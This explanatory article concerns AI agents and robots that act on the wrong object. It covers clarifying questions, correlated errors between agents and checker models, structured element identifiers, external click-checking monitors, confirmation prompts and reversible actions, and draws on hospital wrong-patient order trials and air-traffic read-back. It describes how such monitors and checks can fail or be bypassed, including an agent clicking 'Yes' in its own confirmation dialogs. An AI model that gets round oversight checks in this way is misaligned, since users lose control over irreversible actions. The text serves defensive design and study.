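KnowNo clearly improved the results in both tests with real robots below, but it needed a lot of help. In the first test, the robot sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and in the second, it picked up, put away or threw out objects in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Completed without questions | Completed with questions | How often the robot asked |
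|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 38% | 74% | In 58% of steps and 92% of trials |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 51% | 76% | In 67% of tasks |

In the kitchen, the plans were right 87 percent of the time, which met the target, but the robot didn't always manage to carry them out. It asked about 2.7 questions for each additional task it completed. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot might ask fewer questions in an ordinary household.

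A better language model can reduce the number of questions, though no model can make a request unambiguous if it fits two objects. With the same kitchen target, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86 percent of tasks, compared with 67 percent for Google's PaLM 2. More reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce questions. When Yuan and colleagues had the VLM in UPS reason step by step before giving its probabilities, some versions asked nearly every time.

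Staying silent also has a downside. *CLARA* (2026) describes a system that asks about vague commands. It reports that VLMs without such guidance overestimate how well they understand these commands. In its user study, results were closer to what people wanted after the system asked clarifying questions. The system has not yet controlled a moving robot.

These studies count questions and successes, but they don't measure how long people take to answer or when they stop reading carefully. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that every answer is right. If a robot asks in 67 of 100 tasks and the user picks the wrong option 3 percent of the time, those wrong answers add about two failures. A question that gives the invoice's number, supplier and amount is easier to answer correctly than one that asks which Norbury invoice to delete.

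When a robot asks which cup the user wants and the user replies "the blue one", the robot still has to match those words to a cup. Asking can therefore resolve an ambiguous request, but if the robot has confused the two cups themselves, it may get the right answer and still bring the one containing descaling fluid.

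## Checks that do not depend on the agent's own perception

If a robot has confused two cups, it will often give the same answer when asked to look again, because whatever misled it is still in view. A useful check needs information from another source, such as a code printed on the cup, an accounting program's records, or a person who knows which object they meant.

### When errors are independent

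Two systems make independent errors if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Suppose an agent and a checking model each misidentify an invoice with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong about the same invoice is

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the agent and the checker are each wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25 percent of the time, so the checker misses one agent error in 20. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 2.6 percent of the time, and the checker misses about half of the agent's errors. These figures assume that they make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. If they picked different wrong invoices, the disagreement would still reveal the error.

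A checker whose mistakes are independent of the agent's can catch more of the agent's errors than a more accurate checker that tends to make the same mistakes. For example, a checker that is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the agent, misses 20 percent of the agent's errors, but it also raises many more false alarms than the more accurate checker.

Developers often ask several models and take the majority answer. This works badly when the models favour the same distractor, as the ones Zhang and colleagues tested often did. Language models have the same problem with written questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of test results. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one collection and 60 percent in the other. Both rates were about double the baseline or higher.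 More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so using better models may not solve the problem.

A standard formula estimates how many independent votes *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 VLMs from eight families on questions about images. Models from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.67, so the five Qwen2.5-VL models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters. By a related measure, all 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three. On the VQAv2 test, a vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.7 percent, compared with 86.3 percent for the best single model. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

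Voting also can't help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only about 2 percent. To know how much a vote could help on a task, a developer has to count how often all the models fail together on it.

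A majority vote among models can be wrong even when at least one of them has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3 percent, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Disagreement among models is still a good reason for an agent to stop and ask, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the agent has the right object.

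### Identifiers instead of appearance

A browser keeps a tree of everything on a page, called the document object model (DOM). Operating systems and browsers also provide an accessibility tree, which screen readers use to read interfaces aloud to blind people. *WebFovea* (2026) distinguishes agents that click on pixel coordinates in a screenshot from agents that receive the page as a numbered list of elements. A third method, Set-of-Mark, draws the element labels on the screenshot.

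In the accounting program, element 37 might be the delete button in the row for Norbury-0471. If a new invoice pushes that row down, clicking element 37 can still reach the same button, but clicking the old coordinates hits another row.

The agent may still choose the wrong element, but an ordinary program can now check the choice by comparing the invoice number in the chosen row, character by character, with the number in the user's message. The two Norbury numbers look alike to a person or a VLM, but an exact comparison distinguishes them. The expected number has to come directly from the user's message. If the agent supplies it after misreading the screen, the program compares 0417 with 0417 and approves the deletion.

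The benefit of structured references is hard to measure by comparing finished agents, because the agents usually run on different models. *WebFovea* lists success rates of 47 percent for a screenshot agent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 percent for a DOM agent with the much older GPT-4o. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) instead gives the same models different inputs. Its 1,386 tasks cover an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different periods of the web. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

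| Model | Page code (HTML) | Accessibility tree | Screenshot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.3 | 23.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.3 | 18.3 | 8.8 |

Both models did better with text, though by very different amounts. Text also made Qwen3-VL-8B less sensitive to redesigns. Its success rate varied by 7.4 points across the six designs with HTML and 18.8 points with labelled screenshots. These are small models, and an agent that fails almost every task with screenshots probably has problems besides choosing the wrong element. The strongest agents now complete most desktop tasks in some tests, so they may gain less from text.

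A test with a stronger agent found a smaller benefit. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool that uses the accessibility tree where it can, then recognized text, and the plain image only as a last resort. The tool raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex on Mac tasks from 41.1 to 50.0 percent. In applications with good accessibility information the rate rose from 45.2 to 55.3 percent, and in the others from 27.8 to 33.3 percent. The tool also checks the screen again after each action, so the identifiers may not account for the whole gain. The paper reports similar gains for three other agents, but for each task it used the best result from three settings, one of which was the agent without the tool, so the score couldn't fall below the baseline.

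Many elements also lack the description that would make a reference to them useful. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43 percent of the elements that needed a description had none in the newer of its interface collections. For input controls, the figure was 73 percent, or 69 percent if hint text counts as a description. Some of these elements have a label or text nearby that identifies them. When they don't, the agent may know that element 37 is a button, but it has to judge from the button's appearance what it does.

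### How identifiers fail

An identifier can be reused for a different object, as happened with track number 4474 before the Vincennes shot down the airliner. A web agent faces the same risk if its software renumbers the elements whenever the page changes, because element 37 may then be the delete button for a different invoice. The safer design rejects any reference from an earlier version of the page and makes the agent read the page again.

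*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, warns that a page's DOM or accessibility tree may not reflect the current state of the interface. A check that reads the tree avoids mistakes in reading pixels but repeats any mistake in the tree. For a deletion, it's better to read the number from the database record that the command will delete.

Record numbers can include a check digit, which helps to catch typing errors. Suppose the firm multiplies the four digits of each invoice number by 5, 4, 3 and 2, adds the results, and uses the remainder after division by 11:

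0471: 0×5 + 4×4 + 7×3 + 1×2 = 39, remainder 6

0417: 0×5 + 4×4 + 1×3 + 7×2 = 33, remainder 0

The full numbers are then 0471-6 and 0417-0. If the agent swaps two digits and types 0417-6, the program rejects it. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes the sum by the difference between them. That difference is at most 9, so it is never a multiple of 11, and the method catches every such swap. But it can't catch an agent that picks the wrong row and copies 0417-0 correctly, because that number is valid and belongs to a real invoice.

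Barcodes let a scanner identify a physical object without relying on the object's appearance. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of US guidance for hospitals. It cites an analysis in which tubes containing the wrong patient's blood were less than a third as common in facilities that used electronic identification, such as barcodes on wristbands, as in those that relied on manual methods.

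A scan confirms only the code, so the code has to be attached to the right person or object. Hospital staff sometimes scan a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside, and the computer accepts the scan even though it doesn't confirm who is in the bed. Checking fingerprints or palm veins avoids this problem because the patient has to be present, but privacy laws restrict the use of these checks and some systems work less well for certain groups. Names are a poor substitute because patients can share them. Weatherford and colleagues mention a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient scheduled for surgery.

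A kitchen robot could tell two identical white cups apart using printed square markers, which a camera can decode much like a barcode. But if the markers are on removable lids, somebody may swap the lids. Even a marker fixed to the cup identifies only the cup, so it doesn't show whether someone has replaced the tea with descaling fluid.

### A click check outside the agent

When a screen offers no reliable identifiers, a separate program can check each click before it takes effect. The check in *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a small square of the screenshot around the click with example images of permitted and restricted targets. It also compares the agent's written reasoning with example descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. The best version relies mainly on the image comparison and uses the text comparison only to block additional clicks. The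 check takes about 14 milliseconds.

The researchers tested it on 260 screenshots from 26 professional programs, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks for each. It blocked 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8 percent of the correct ones. Using the image alone, it blocked 83.1 percent of the wrong clicks. Adding the text blocked 34 more of the 780 wrong clicks without blocking any more correct ones.

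Three-quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, so about 96 percent of the blocks were justified. In ordinary use, where most clicks are right, the share would be much lower. If *p* is the share of clicks that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong clicks that the check blocks, and *s* the share of correct clicks that it allows, then

P(wrong | blocked) = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]

If 5 percent of clicks are wrong, 1,000 clicks include 50 errors, and the check blocks about 44 of them. It also blocks about 106 of the 950 correct clicks, so only 29 percent of the clicks it blocks are wrong. If 1 percent of clicks are wrong, that share falls to 7 percent.

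The check would still be valuable for some actions. If 5 percent of the agent's clicks were wrong without the check, fewer than 1 percent of the clicks it allows would be wrong. But a person who had to review all 150 blocks would soon learn that most of them are false alarms. It makes more sense to use the check only for clicks that could delete something, send something or make a payment.

The simulated errors may also be easier to detect than real ones. The paper compares images of the correct elements with "random crops", which suggests that many of the simulated wrong clicks landed at random places, whereas real wrong clicks usually hit another element. The check was least accurate, at 75 percent, in Premiere, Blender and PowerPoint, which have many small, similar icons.

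The check wouldn't help with the Norbury invoices. The researchers state that it can't tell which file an agent has selected or whether an email has the right recipient. A small square around one delete icon in an invoice list looks much like a square around any other. The agent's reasoning doesn't help either if the agent believes it is deleting invoice 0471. And if the check receives the agent's old screenshot instead of a new one, it will miss any later change in the list.

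Some checking models examine the click itself rather than relying on the agent's description of it. Lee and colleagues trained one whose input includes a marker at the click's exact coordinates. They hid the agent's stated intent in 30 percent of the training examples of errors so that the model would rely on it less. With this model's help, the average success rate of Gemini 3 Flash across three tests rose from 41.4 to 50.4 percent. A different checking model, made for mobile interfaces, lowered it to 36.1 percent.

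The checking model, which belongs to the Qwen3-VL family, also helped an agent from the same family, Qwen3-VL-32B, raising its success rate from 31.0 to 38.3 percent. Gemini's slightly larger gain would be consistent with models from different families making more independent errors, but two agents are too few to show this. The checking model also kept a summary of the agent's progress, and this summary accounts for part of both gains.

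### Read-back in air traffic control

People can provide an independent check because they know which object they meant. Air traffic control uses a routine called read-back. When a controller gives an important instruction, such as a new altitude or permission to enter a runway, the pilot repeats it with the aircraft's call sign. The controller listens and corrects any mistake.

Suppose a controller tells flight 471 to descend, and the pilot of flight 417 thinks the instruction is for them. If that pilot repeats the altitude and adds "417", the controller can hear that the wrong aircraft has answered. If the pilot repeated only the altitude, the read-back would match the instruction even though the wrong plane was descending.

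Read-back depends on attention, and a controller who expects to hear "471" may hear it even when the pilot says "417". Repeating an identifier also isn't enough if it now refers to something else. An agent's read-back should therefore include a fact about the object it has found, such as the supplier and amount on the invoice or the cup's location.

### Trials with wrong-patient orders

Hospitals have tested confirmation prompts on a large scale because doctors sometimes order a drug or test in the wrong patient's electronic record. This error is a misassociation because the order is correct but was meant for another patient.

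To count wrong-patient orders, researchers look for a specific sequence. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) define it as an order that a clinician places, cancels within 10 minutes, and then places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) checked 223 such sequences and confirmed that 170, or 76 percent, were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

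Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 providers to one of three groups and recorded 901,776 ordering sessions over about six months. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to confirm them with one click. Another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before opening the order screen. The third group saw no prompt. The table compares this trial with four other studies.

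| Measure | Type of study | Wrong-patient orders |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming identity with one click | Randomized trial | Odds 16% lower |
| Re-entering initials, gender and age | Same randomized trial | Odds 40% lower |
| Confirming identity after a 2.5-second delay | Before and after, five emergency departments | Rate 30% lower |
| One open record instead of up to four | Randomized trial | No significant difference |
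| More distinctive names for newborns | Before and after, one intensive care unit | Odds 36% lower |
| Photograph in the record | Observational, one children's hospital system | Odds 40% lower |

Re-entering the details probably works better than a single click because it makes the clinician think of a particular patient. People can click a familiar alert without reading it. The difference is fairly well established, since the trial was large and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the odds ratios don't overlap (0.72 to 0.98 with one click and 0.50 to 0.71 with re-entry).

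But prompts take time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session in Adelman's trial and took experienced users about 4 seconds in a later project. In the emergency departments with the delay, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and averting each error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is only about 3 seconds per order, but physicians had to confirm some 1,700 orders to avert one error. Most of the effect lasted, as the reduction was still 25 percent two years later, according to The Hospitalist.

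One trial found no benefit from limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time. Experts had thought that clinicians who switched between several open records were more likely to place orders in the wrong one. Researchers at a large New York health system randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of either one open record or four. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions in the one-record group and 88.0 in the four-record group.

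Clinicians who could open four records completed 66 percent of their sessions with only one open, which made any benefit harder to detect. But the result is plausible, because a clinician can open the wrong record even when it is the only one on the screen. According to Weatherford and colleagues, clinicians got around limits on open records by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, and the revised US guidance no longer recommends these limits.

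Other measures make the objects easier to tell apart without adding a prompt. Columbia University describes a unit that replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". Photographs also make patients easier to tell apart. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield et al., 2020) examined about 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer errors in records with a photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde et al., 2024) found the 40 percent difference for children. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways.

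All the order figures come from errors that clinicians noticed and corrected, so they don't show whether the measures also reduced unnoticed errors, which are the most dangerous. The clinicians were also checking their own choices, whereas someone who supervises an agent has to check a choice they didn't make and may know less about the object.

### What a confirmation prompt has to contain

A confirmation prompt can catch a misassociation only if its content depends on which object the agent has chosen. "Delete this invoice?" looks the same for both Norbury invoices, so a user who wants the duplicate deleted will click "Yes" even if the agent has selected the wrong one.

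A better prompt would be "Delete Norbury-0417, which is unpaid and has no other copy?" The user can compare this with what they asked for. The number alone may not be enough, because 0417 is easy to misread as 0471. The payment status is a second clue, and a user who meant to delete a duplicate will see that "no other copy" is wrong.

The details in a confirmation prompt must come from the record that the software is about to change. If the agent writes the prompt, it may ask for permission to delete Norbury-0471 when its click would delete 0417. The user would approve the intended deletion, and the agent would delete the wrong record. The accounting program can avoid this by looking up the selected record itself and showing its details. A robot could show the user a live picture of the cup in its gripper instead of repeating "the cup left of the kettle".

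The prompt also has to reach a person. A computer-use agent that operates the accounting program can click "Yes" in its dialogs, and will probably do so because it believes it has the right invoice. The program could send the request to the user's phone, or require a login that the agent doesn't have.

For the most harmful actions, the user could retype the invoice number, as clinicians retyped their patients' details. The user should take the number from the original request or the paper bill, because copying it from the prompt doesn't check whether the agent chose the right invoice. People stop reading prompts that are nearly always right, so it is better to save them for actions that a user can't easily reverse.

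### Actions that can be reversed

Some wrong matches will pass every check. The harm then depends on what the system has already done and whether someone can still undo it.

A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens. If the accounting program lists the records a command would delete, with their amounts and payment status, someone may notice Norbury-0417 in the list. Like a prompt, the preview has to come from the program's own records.

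A delay gives people time to notice an error after they have approved it. Let *F*(*D*) be the probability that someone notices a wrong action within a delay *D*, and *c* the cost if nobody does. If cancelling costs nothing, a wrong action has an expected cost of

[1 − *F*(*D*)] × *c*

A delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake before it ends. In 2018, clinicians at one large health system cancelled about 386,000 of 21.4 million orders within 30 minutes, according to Spector and colleagues. About 11,500 of these were apparent wrong-patient orders, which the clinicians then placed for another patient. The clinicians had a good chance of seeing their mistake because they were still working in the records. When an agent works overnight, nobody is watching, so a 30-minute delay may achieve nothing.

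Undo works only if someone notices the mistake before the record is permanently erased. Many programs move deleted records to a bin and erase them after 30 days. If an agent deletes the Norbury invoice by mistake and the supplier doesn't complain about the unpaid bill until 60 days later, the record will be gone. The firm should keep deleted invoices at least until it would normally discover that one was missing. Restoring the record also doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime, such as a late fee or a tax return with the wrong total.

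A robot that closes its gripper slowly and with little force can stop before it breaks a fragile object or squeezes someone's hand. If it is fetching a cup of tea, it can then lift the cup slightly and compare its weight with what it expects. This would catch an empty cup, but a full cup of descaling fluid may weigh about the same as a full cup of tea. A gentle grip also does nothing to prevent the harm from giving someone the wrong drink. The robot's last chance to prevent that is to put the cup down and identify it before the person picks it up.

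Some actions can't be undone. The firm can't recall an email that a competitor has read, and it may never recover a payment that the recipient has withdrawn. *Embryo mix-up due to erroneous identification* traces mix-ups in fertility treatment to misidentified patients and specimens. It concludes that staff could have prevented them by following clear procedures and verifying the identity of both the patient and the sample before the transfer. Both checks are needed because a correctly labelled embryo can still go to the wrong patient.
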